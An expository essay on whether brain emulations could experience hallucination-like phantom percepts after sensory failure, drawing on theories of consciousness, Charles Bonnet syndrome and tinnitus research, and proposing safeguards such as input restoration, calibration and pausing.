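Suppose an emulation's camera fails and, a simulated day later, its visual cortex produces the activity that normally represents a man in a red cloak. Whether anyone sees the man depends on what experience requires, and philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about that.

### Is the right organisation enough?

Functionalists define a mental state by its role: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. If they are right, a percept could exist in silicon as well as in neurons. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, cites an argument by Tyler Bancroft that also supports this possibility. Neuroscientists generally think that the brain produces consciousness. Brain cells obey the laws of physics, so equations can describe them to any precision, and a computer can solve the equations. Bancroft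 concludes only that people must consider the possibility of conscious simulations, which leaves open whether simulated consciousness would be real consciousness.

The philosopher David Chalmers has a stronger argument. Suppose surgeons replaced the neurons of a woman with Charles Bonnet syndrome (CBS), one at a time, with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. Her brain's organisation would never change, so she would go on saying that the man's cloak is bright red. If chips couldn't support experience, the red would have to vanish suddenly or fade. A sudden loss would mean that a single chip ended it, which seems arbitrary. If it faded, she would sincerely describe a bright red that she could barely see, although nothing had impaired her judgement. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that the red stays. Patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they see,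 are a possible counterexample, but not a close match, because their brain damage may also affect their judgement.

If Chalmers is right, an emulation with the same organisation as the woman's brain would see the cloak as she does. But not all phantom activity would be conscious. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) discusses two functionalist theories that allow conscious emulations. On the higher-order theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the person has a thought about it, and on the global workspace theory, when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. On either theory, activity that never spread beyond the early visual cortex would probably go unnoticed.

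Mandelbaum points out that a wiring diagram omits dopamine, serotonin and other chemicals that change how neurons behave. In the worm *C. elegans*, such chemicals affect every neuron and connection. A drug can quickly cause hallucinations without altering the wiring. An emulation could therefore have the right connections and still have different phantom percepts from the original person, or none.

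### Does experience need biology?

On the biological theory, which Mandelbaum associates with the philosopher Ned Block, consciousness depends on the particular machinery of neurons, including how they convert signals between electrical and chemical form. If that is right, an emulation on an ordinary computer could describe the man in the cloak and steer its body away from him without consciously seeing anything.

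Block draws on an experiment in which people briefly saw 12 letters in three rows. They could name only three or four when asked for as many as possible. But when a cue given after the letters disappeared indicated which row to name, they could name three or four from any row. Block infers that people see all the letters but can report only a few, so being conscious can't be the same as being available for report. Even if he is right, consciousness may depend on a different function from the one these functionalist theories propose, so the experiment doesn't show that experience requires neurons.

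Supporters of integrated information theory reach a similar conclusion about ordinary computers for a different reason. They think consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, whatever program it runs. On this view, the same emulation might feel a phantom percept on specially built hardware but not on an ordinary computer.

Much of this dispute is about whether simulating a brain would produce real experience, as simulating a calculator produces real sums, or would only model it, as simulating a storm makes nothing wet. Nobody has found a way to settle this. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a blog post replying to Mandelbaum, accepts that people know little about which things are conscious, but objects that this was already well known. Linssen and Koene write that a sufficiently detailed brain simulation would experience sensations, but they assume that emulation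 is feasible and leave aside the debate about consciousness.

### Does experience need a living body?

Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment*, ask what a vat would have to do to keep a brain alive and supply it with the signals it used to receive. The vat would need to adjust the blood supply to each region of the brain from moment to moment, and the brain would need to regulate the vat in return, as it regulates the heart and hormones. To imitate sight, the vat would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's commands to move the eyes. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that such a vat would be a kind of body. They assume by default that experience depends on brain and body together, in contact with a world.

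This view fits phantom percepts in one way, because Cosmelli and Thompson stress that the brain generates most of its activity itself. They cite an estimate that it needs no more than 1% of its energy to deal with demands from its surroundings. An emulation that lost a camera would therefore keep most of its activity.

But the view also oddly implies that the most extreme deprivation could be the least harmful. An emulation that lost its camera but kept a working body might see the man in the cloak, whereas a brain model with no body might experience nothing. Studies of people with CBS can't test this, because these people all have living bodies. It is also unclear what would count as a body for an emulation. Cosmelli and Thompson require one that regulates itself and interacts with the outside world, which a robot might do more easily than a figure in a virtual room.

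Mandelbaum considers embodiment a small obstacle, because engineers who could copy a whole brain could surely add inputs, outputs and some objects to interact with. That underestimates what embodiment requires, which includes the body's internal regulation as well as its senses and limbs. Rupert, in *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology*, objects that studying bodily processes doesn't help explain why any physical process comes with experience. This is a fair point, but theories about the brain alone don't explain it either.

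| What experience depends on | Phantom percepts in an emulation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Functional organisation | Probably much like the original person's | How much detail the model must copy |
| Biological or other physical features | Activity and reports without experience, at least on an ordinary computer | Which features matter |
| A living body in contact with a world | Possible only with a suitable body | Whether a robot or simulated body is enough |

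### Sandberg's case for caution

Since nobody knows which position is right, Sandberg (2014) argues in *Ethics of brain emulations*, in a passage BioEdge quotes, that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original and treat it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, people should treat pinching an emulated mouse's tail as cruel too. He told Live Science that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so he prefers a "better safe than sorry" approach. For emulated animals, this might mean providing virtual painkillers or leaving out the systems that produce pain.

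Neither measure would do much about phantom percepts, which usually distress people by frightening them rather than hurting them. But the principle is easy to apply. Any sighted adult might hallucinate after losing their sight, so operators should assume that an emulation of a sighted adult might too.

Sandberg warns that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, which strengthens the case for caution. A damaged emulation might suffer in ways that its original never did, for example if missing connections made its sensory areas overactive. Operators should therefore guard against the kinds of suffering the original person could feel, and also against kinds that person could not.

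Repairing a camera promptly is an easy precaution, but caution could also mean giving up research that would help patients. That is a much greater sacrifice, and someone who is confident that computers can't be conscious will think it unjustified.

### Metzinger's case for a ban

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because he thinks caution after the fact is not enough. He argues that people should never risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons. Artificial consciousness could bring such an increase, perhaps irreversibly, and nobody can calculate the risk without good theories of consciousness and suffering, so he concludes that taking it is unethical. He would shorten or extend the ban as knowledge improves.

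The scale he worries about could come from copying emulations and running them fast. If 1,000 copies of an emulation run at ten times ordinary speed and share a faulty sensory interface, one hour of real time contains 10,000 simulated hours of faulty input, which is more than a year of experience if the copies experience anything.

Sandberg disagrees with Metzinger about how to learn more. He told Live Science that answering the question may require building a human emulation and asking it whether it is conscious and in pain. "We have to build these systems," he said. Metzinger's ban would prevent anyone from building one. Metzinger admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be what first creates it.

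*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the case for a ban unsound as it stands. It says Metzinger predicts human-like suffering in artefacts, and that the argument rests on a category error. But Metzinger allows that machine suffering might be very unlike ours. An emulation of a person is also a special case, because its builders would be trying to make it as human-like as possible.

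#### Is "suffering" too vague?

Another objection is that arguments like Sandberg's don't define suffering, so nobody can say what it would mean for software to suffer. One reply is that medicine has the same problem. Doctors study and treat pain even though the standard definition describes it as an unpleasant experience, which makes sense only to someone who has had one. People also need a definition less for an emulation than for an unfamiliar machine, because an emulation copies a being whose suffering they already recognise.

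Metzinger replies by offering a definition. Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, presented a first, "rudimentary" one, and his 2021 paper sets out four conditions that any suffering system must meet. They can be applied to phantom percepts:

- **Consciousness.** The system must experience something.
- **A self-model.** It must experience the bad state as its own.
- **Negative valence.** It must want the state to end. Lullin's visions did not meet this condition, because he enjoyed them.
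- **Transparency.** The state must seem immediately real, so that the system can't distance itself from it.

Insight does not necessarily prevent suffering, though the last condition might suggest that it does. Metzinger separates doubting an experience from being able to step back from it. A woman may know that the face in the mirror is a hallucination and still fear it as immediately as ever. This fits the finding that many people with CBS are distressed despite having insight.

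If an emulation of an adult were conscious, it would probably also meet the other three conditions, because it would have copied them from the person. Metzinger also counts the frustration of basic bodily preferences as suffering, such as the preference for senses and movements that work together. A mismatched sensory interface might therefore cause suffering without a phantom percept.

Metzinger claims that the conditions in his definition are necessary, not sufficient, and he offers no test for consciousness. His definition makes the objection of vagueness much weaker, but operators still couldn't use it to find out whether a particular emulation was suffering.

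### What could an emulation's reports show?

The obvious way to detect a phantom percept is to ask, but an emulation might be unable to answer because it has no working speech, runs too briefly, or is a copy of a mouse. Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation could have a life not worth experiencing and be unable to express its wishes. Even an emulation that could speak might not mention its phantom percepts, as many patients don't.

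Operators could also misread a report. If an emulation said that a man was standing in its virtual room, they might check the room's software for an error, find none, and dismiss the remark. To recognize a phantom percept, they would have to compare the report with the signals the interface sent.

With that comparison, a report could be good evidence of a false percept in the functional sense, because the emulation would be describing a man who isn't in its visual input. It would be much weaker evidence of experience. A faithful copy of a person with CBS would say "I see a man" whether or not the biological theory is true, because the same processes would produce the words. Sandberg expects an emulation's answers to be philosophically relevant, and they might be, especially if it described its experience in unexpected ways.

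### Confident mistakes in mice

Researchers face a similar problem with animals, which can't describe what they hear. In *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice*, Schmack, Bosc and colleagues (2021) got around it by having mice and people decide whether noise contained a faint sound. People rated their confidence on a slider, while the researchers measured the mice's confidence by how long they waited for a reward after choosing. A "hallucination-like percept" was a confident report of a sound on a trial without one.

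In people, these mistakes were more common among those who said they tended to hallucinate. In mice, they became more common when the animals had more reason to expect a sound, and after a dose of ketamine, which can cause hallucinations in people. The antipsychotic drug haloperidol eliminated the effect, according to Schmack's summary in *Antibody-mediated autoimmunity in symptom-based disorders*. Dopamine in part of the brain also rose before the mistakes. Adam Kepecs, one of the researchers, told WashU Medicine that higher dopamine seems to make the brain rely more on existing beliefs. An emulation without dopamine might therefore make different mistakes from its original.

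Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, note that not every false alarm is a hallucination, because an animal may answer "yes" in the hope of a reward. Their mathematical model of such decisions shows how hard the two can be to tell apart. It works with odds, so a probability of 40% becomes 40/60:

odds of the percept = odds from the senses × odds from expectation

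odds of answering "yes" correctly = odds of the percept × odds of a reward for "yes"

In the model, the animal answers "yes" if the second result is at least 1, and that result also sets its confidence. The figures below are invented and describe a trial with no sound.

| Animal | Evidence from the senses | Expectation of a sound | Percept | Expected reward for "yes" | Confidence in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
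| Expects a sound | 40% | 70% | 61% | 50% | 61% |
| Expects a reward | 40% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 61% |

Both animals answer "yes" with the same confidence, but only the first one's perception is biased towards hearing a sound. Researchers have to vary expectation and reward independently to tell the two cases apart. In an emulation, operators might also be able to measure the two influences in the simulated neurons.

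A more serious problem is that the test could miss phantom percepts like those in CBS. Buck and colleagues value confident false alarms because they resemble the conviction with which people with psychosis experience hallucinations. But people with CBS or tinnitus usually know that nothing is there. Someone with tinnitus who is asked whether there is a sound in the room could confidently and correctly answer "no" while hearing a constant ringing. An emulation that knew its percepts were phantom could likewise pass the test while still having them.

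Spontaneous behaviour might reveal some of what the test misses. *Preclinical models for evaluating psychedelics in the treatment of major depressive disorder* mentions macaques that seemed to catch invisible flies after high doses of psilocybin. The monkeys may have been hallucinating flies or seeing still things move. An emulation with a body might likewise reach for objects that were absent from the input its interface sent.

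None of this behaviour proves that anyone is having an experience. The model by Buck and colleagues consists of a few equations and can produce confident false alarms, but nobody thinks it hears anything. When we infer that mice have experiences, we also rely on their brains being biologically like ours. An emulation on a computer lacks that similarity, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence that it experiences anything.

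### Reading images from simulated activity

Operators could try to decode the emulation's activity directly instead of relying on its behaviour. They would show the emulation thousands of pictures, train a program to match each picture to the activity it causes, and run the program on activity recorded while the camera was off. If the program produced a picture of a man in a cloak, they would know what the activity represented.

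Operators would need to guard against the decoder finding images in noise. A decoder whose only outputs are "face" and "house" will produce one of them even when the activity represents neither. Reichert and colleagues' decoder produced blank images from the deprived network before the network adapted, which was a useful check. Operators could similarly test an emulation's decoder on scrambled activity and require it to output no image.

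Even a reliable decoder could mistake a memory or deliberate imagery for a phantom percept. Hahamy's group found that the location of brain activity didn't distinguish imagery from hallucinations, but its timing did. The decoder might also pick up activity that the emulation doesn't notice, just as the visual cortex of people with CBS is overactive even between hallucinations.

An emulation would allow a further test that is impossible in people. Operators could save its state, run it once unchanged and once with the suspicious activity silenced, and compare what it says. If it mentions the man only in the first run, the activity helped cause the report. That would be fairly good evidence that the percept was conscious if the workspace theory is right, but no evidence about experience if the biological theory is right. The test could do harm, since each run might repeat a frightening experience.

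Decoding can therefore show content, but only together with a theory of consciousness can it say anything about experience.

### Would the percepts distress the emulation?

If an emulation is conscious and has the relevant emotions, the factors that seem to affect distress in people are a reasonable starting point for predicting its distress. Copying those emotions may be difficult, because fear involves a racing heart and stress hormones as well as the brain. An emulation without a detailed body might feel fear less, or differently. The proportion of people with CBS who are distressed therefore may not apply to emulations.

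Knowing the cause could help an emulation, as it seems to help patients. Operators could explain the cause better than any doctor can, by showing the emulation a recording of its own visual cortex. But an emulation that did not know it was an emulation might conclude that it was going mad, and telling it the truth could frighten it in a different way.

An emulation might have little control over its phantom percepts. The tricks that help some people with CBS, such as blinking, may not work if its simulated eyes don't work. In a virtual world, it would also have trouble checking what was real. Chomanski quotes Schwitzgebel and Garza, who write that whoever runs such a world would have "godlike powers" over its inhabitants. To the emulation, a phantom man could look exactly like one that an operator had inserted.

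Whether an emulation could stop the experience would depend on other people, since it could pause itself only if someone had given it the means. Under the definition Chomanski uses, a person is vulnerable to someone else if they need something that only that other person can provide and is free to withhold. Many emulations would be vulnerable in this way because they would rely on others for sensory input. Small children are comparably dependent but grow out of it, whereas an emulation with an adult's mind might stay dependent for its whole existence. The experiments with noise suggest that this lack of control would make an unpleasant percept harder to bear, but not that it would make a pleasant one unpleasant.

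Even an emulation with a working voice could have difficulty telling someone about a phantom percept. If it ran at 100 times ordinary speed and asked an operator whether the man in the cloak was real, a ten-second reply would last almost 17 simulated minutes.

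## How could phantom percepts in an emulation be prevented?

Treatments for phantom percepts in people make the percepts either rarer or easier to live with, and few clearly do both. Someone running an emulation would have options that no doctor has, such as pausing the emulation. Nobody has tested any of these options on an emulation, so the evidence for them comes from small networks, animals and people.

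### Restoring the input

The obvious treatment for Charles Bonnet syndrome (CBS) is to improve eyesight. *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders* reports that hallucinations typically subside once people with reversible conditions such as cataracts can see properly again. The evidence for this is limited, because Nielsen and colleagues could cite only case reports, and doctors are more likely to publish cases that ended well. In these reports, patients stopped seeing things such as devil worshippers, flying cars and text on walls after cataract surgery.

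There is also weak evidence in the other direction. In AREDS2, a large American study of age-related eye disease, people who had had cataract surgery were more likely to report symptoms of CBS (Rosenthal, 2021, *Age related eye diseases and Charles Bonnet syndrome in AREDS2*). The surgery may not have caused the symptoms, since people who needed it may have had worse eyes to begin with.

Partial repair helps fewer people. *Charles Bonnet syndrome improves when treatment is effective in age-related macular degeneration* (Singh and Sørensen, 2011) is a retrospective study of patients who had received ranibizumab, a drug injected into the eye. Hallucinations improved in 23% of them, and improvement was associated with better eyesight. Glasses are the simplest repair on record. *Nonpsychotic Hallucinations and Impaired Vision* (Somoza-Cano, Abuyakoub and colleagues, 2021) describes a 93-year-old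 man who went to an emergency department with complex hallucinations while his glasses were being repaired. The hallucinations stopped when his vision improved.

Hearing aids are the usual way to restore input in people with tinnitus. In 2018, Sereda and colleagues reviewed eight trials with 590 people who used hearing aids, sound generators or devices that combined the two. No type of device was clearly better than another, and the trials provided no usable comparison with having no device.

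Results for cochlear implants are more striking but more mixed. Ramakers and colleagues (2015) reviewed 18 studies of people with hearing loss in both ears. Depending on the study, tinnitus disappeared in 8% to 45% of patients and became weaker in another 25% to 72%, but got worse in up to 25%. Up to 10% of people who had no tinnitus before the operation developed it afterwards. This may be because inserting the electrodes can destroy some of the remaining hearing.

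Switching an implant off better tests whether the restored input is what helps. In 2008, Van de Heyning and colleagues gave implants to 21 people who had severe tinnitus after going deaf in one ear. After two years, their average loudness rating had fallen from 8.5 to 2.5 out of 10, but it was about 6 when the device was off. Sound from the implant might have partly masked the tinnitus. Still, implants encode sound crudely, so input may not need to be perfect to reduce a phantom percept.

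### Calming the visual cortex

The best-tested way to reduce hallucinations without restoring sight is the weak inhibitory current tried in Newcastle. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation in the treatment of visual hallucinations* (2022), daSilva Morgan, Schumacher and colleagues gave 16 people with CBS four days of real stimulation and four days of a placebo, in random order and at least four weeks apart. The placebo current ran only briefly at the start and end, which produced the same tingling. Neither the participants nor the researchers could reliably tell the placebo from the real stimulation.

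People typically hallucinated every few hours at the start. They rated their hallucinations as less frequent after the real current than after the placebo (p = 0.007). Most either moved one step on an eight-step scale, such as from "every few hours" to "every few days", or did not change. Episodes did not get shorter, nobody stopped hallucinating, and a cruder measure of frequency showed no clear effect (p = 0.08). The benefit had worn off by the next treatment week. Seven people had headaches with the real current and one did with the placebo, but nobody's sight got worse.

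The people who improved tended to have EEGs that had suggested a more excitable visual cortex before treatment. This supports the idea that the current works by reducing excitability, although any EEG changes also occurred with the placebo. *Consecutive sessions of transcranial direct current stimulation do not remediate visual hallucinations* (Elder, Colloby and colleagues, 2019) found no benefit from the same kind of treatment in 40 people with Lewy body dementia. Reducing excitability in the visual cortex may help only when overexcitability there is causing the hallucinations.

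### Less distress from the same hallucinations

In the Newcastle trial, people found their hallucinations less upsetting and less irritating after both the week of real current and the week of sham current. daSilva Morgan and colleagues suggest that company and information helped, because the researchers visited people at home, encouraged them to talk about their hallucinations and reassured them about CBS. So the real current affected how often people hallucinated, but something common to both weeks probably affected how they felt about their hallucinations.

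The podcast study by Higgins and colleagues fits this pattern, but its main outcomes were mood and the effect of CBS on people's lives, so it can't show whether an explanation makes hallucinations rarer. A single case suggests it might. In *An auditory Charles Bonnet Syndrome managed with psychological intervention* (2023), Karoui, Mediouni and colleagues treated a 76-year-old man with poor sight and hearing who had visual and auditory hallucinations. They told him he was not mentally ill and taught him to close his eyes and blink repeatedly, and his hallucinations improved.

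In *Visual hallucinations in neurological and ophthalmological disease*, O'Brien, Taylor and colleagues (2020) present guidelines from a 2018 expert workshop that put explanation ahead of drugs. They recommend telling people with eye disease about hallucinations before they have any. They found no drug for Charles Bonnet syndrome with enough evidence to support routine use, and they advise against specific treatment for hallucinations that distress neither the patient nor a carer.

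Operators could apply the same advice by explaining phantom percepts to the person before the scan, so that the emulation would remember the explanation from the start. This would take almost no effort. It might make the emulation report more phantom percepts, as instructions did with the army recruits, but the emulation would probably fear them less.

### What to send when there is nothing to sense

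When a camera or microphone fails, the simplest option is for the sensory interface to send zeros. A common-sense alternative is to send the activity that a healthy retina produces in the dark or a healthy auditory nerve produces in silence, which would at least keep the simulated brain in a familiar state.

The proposal to supply normal resting activity instead of zeros makes most sense for balance. Zeros from only one inner ear could make the room seem to spin, while resting activity from both would signal that the head is still.

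The volunteers in the blindfold and earplug studies still received normal resting signals from healthy eyes and ears, yet most of them had phantom percepts. Simulated resting activity might be a good way to bridge a gap of a few simulated minutes in an emulation's sensory input, but it probably would not prevent phantom percepts for days.

The simplified calculation of central gain shows why. The table uses the same invented figures, in which a healthy nerve's firing averages 100 and half of it is spontaneous.

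| What the interface sends | Average firing | Gain after adaptation | Output when there is no sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal mix of sound and silence | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Zeros | 0 | Any value | 0 |
| Normal resting activity only | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Resting activity at twice the normal rate | 100 | 1 | 100 |

In this model, resting activity is eventually worse than zeros because the increased gain amplifies it. Zeros would be safer only if the simulated brain had no noise of its own. Doubling the resting rate keeps the gain normal, but makes the output as high as if a sound were always playing. Resting activity that does not match what the scanned brain is adapted to is therefore another kind of noise.

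Matching the resting activity of a person's optic nerves would be difficult. Each nerve has about a million fibres, which fire at different rates. Nobody can record them all in a living person, so builders would have to estimate the rates from other people or from animals.

For longer gaps, a better substitute would be varied sights and sounds with a normal average level. Variety matters because Reichert and colleagues' network produced false images even when it received one intact picture for too long. Recordings would need the least computing, but a recorded street would not shift when the emulation moved its eyes, and the mismatch could make it feel sick. A virtual room that responded to movement would avoid this but need more computing. Either way, operators would have to tell the emulation that the scene was a substitute, because otherwise they would be deceiving it.

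### Testing the interface before a long run

Linssen and Koene propose testing an emulation at two levels. Tests of network dynamics would measure how much and how regularly the neurons fire, which neurons fire together, and how the network responds to stimuli and to its own spontaneous activity. Tests of thinking and behaviour would range from mazes and memory games to questions about the person's own past. They suggest running the first tests right after the upload, before the emulation's personality has had time to change in response to its new existence.

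Engineers could also use the network tests to calibrate the interface. Before the scan, they could record the person's brain responses to a set of pictures and sounds. They could then present the same set to the emulation and adjust the interface until the responses matched. Even a small error can have a large effect, as it did for the listeners who heard pitch-shifted speech. The rest of the simulated brain would have to be active during calibration, as the steering of Minnick's simulated fly showed.

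Each calibration run should be short and start from the same saved state. Otherwise the simulated brain might adapt to a bad setting, and the engineers would mistake it for a good one. The main drawback is that a conscious emulation would experience the effects of every failed setting.

Tests given right after an upload would miss faults that develop slowly. Most of the blindfolded volunteers would have passed a test given as soon as the blindfolds went on, because their hallucinations had not started yet. Operators would need to repeat the tests of spontaneous activity after a simulated day and again after several days.

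Fidelity can also conflict with well-being. Linssen and Koene want the tests to measure how closely an emulation matches the original person, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. By that standard, an emulation of someone with CBS would be less faithful if its hallucinations disappeared. The person should decide whether to preserve them, ideally before the scan.

Linssen and Koene call for legal standards on minimum fidelity and for clear liability if running an emulation at too low a fidelity damages it. Their proposal does not mention phantom percepts or what signals the senses should send at rest. Sandberg and Bostrom come closer in their 2008 roadmap, where they call for sensory signals that make sense to the brain and discuss how good a virtual environment must be. They describe what emulations would need but give no procedure for operators whose camera has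 failed. More specific guidance may exist elsewhere.

### Limiting simulated time

Restarting an emulation from the same saved state every simulated hour would leave too little time for slow plasticity. Judging by the blindfolded volunteers, this should prevent most complex images, but not faint sounds like the ones people hear in a silent room.

Restarting an emulation often has serious drawbacks for anything except brief experiments. An emulation restarted every hour would lose its memory of that hour, so it could not hold a job, get to know anyone or learn to use a new interface. If it is conscious, operators would also be erasing part of its life with each restart.

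### Holding excitability fixed

Operators could instead stop the simulated neurons from becoming more excitable. In Reichert and colleagues' network, blank input produced no shapes until the biases had adapted, so preventing that adaptation should block the slow route to phantom percepts. But the same adaptation helped the network to recognise damaged pictures. An emulation with fixed excitability would lose that benefit, which would be most useful when its interface was new or partly broken.

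A compromise would be to limit how far each neuron can adapt. In the worked example of a single unit, full adaptation to lost input raised the bias by 2. The table shows the effect of capping that rise at 0.5.

| Limit on adaptation | Activity without input | Activity when input returns |
|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | 0.033 | 0.20 |
| Bias can rise by 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.65 |

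The limited unit stays quiet without input and overreacts much less when its input returns. Nobody knows what limit would work best for a whole brain, or whether one limit would suit every area.

Operators could also copy the Newcastle treatment by making the visual cortex slightly less excitable. Linssen and Koene point out that software could swap one type of neuron for another while an emulation runs, even in a single brain region, so this could be far more precise than passing a current through the skull. But the trial's modest results give little reason to expect a cure, and too large a change could weaken real sight.

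### Watching for a build-up

Hahamy's group found that activity in the visual cortex rose before people reported a hallucination, so monitoring this activity might give some warning. In *EEG changes associated with hallucinations caused by Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, Jolly, Assaf and colleagues (2026) report that alpha rhythms at the back of the head were weaker when hallucinations began than when they ended. Weak alpha usually accompanies a more excitable visual cortex.

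Excitability is a better early sign of phantom percepts than average firing. In Reichert and colleagues' model, the biases, which set how excitable the neurons are, rose for some time before any shapes appeared. Operators of an emulation could read excitability directly, whereas doctors can only estimate it. Average firing returns to normal as the neurons adapt, so an alarm based on it would switch off just as the risk increased.

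Even a good monitor would raise false alarms, because dreams and deliberate imagery also activate the visual cortex. It would also intrude on the emulation's privacy. Linssen and Koene warn that outsiders could use recordings of a whole simulated brain to access its memories and mental states. A monitor that tracked only excitability would reveal less than one that decoded images.

### Pausing

Pausing the emulation stops both plasticity and any experience, because no simulated time passes. This follows from how the software works, so it needs no evidence from people. In a fast emulation, the pause would have to be automatic, because many simulated hours could pass before an operator responded to a broken camera.

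Pausing the emulation does not undo adaptation that has already happened. If a camera fault went unnoticed for a simulated day, the neurons could overreact when the signal returned, so operators might restore it gradually. They could also return to a backup from before the fault, which would remove the adaptation along with everything the emulation had learned since.

The emulation would also miss whatever happened in the outside world, and it would depend on someone else to restart it. A pause button of its own, with an agreed restart time, would reduce that dependence. The experiments with loud noise suggest such a button might help even if the emulation never pressed it.
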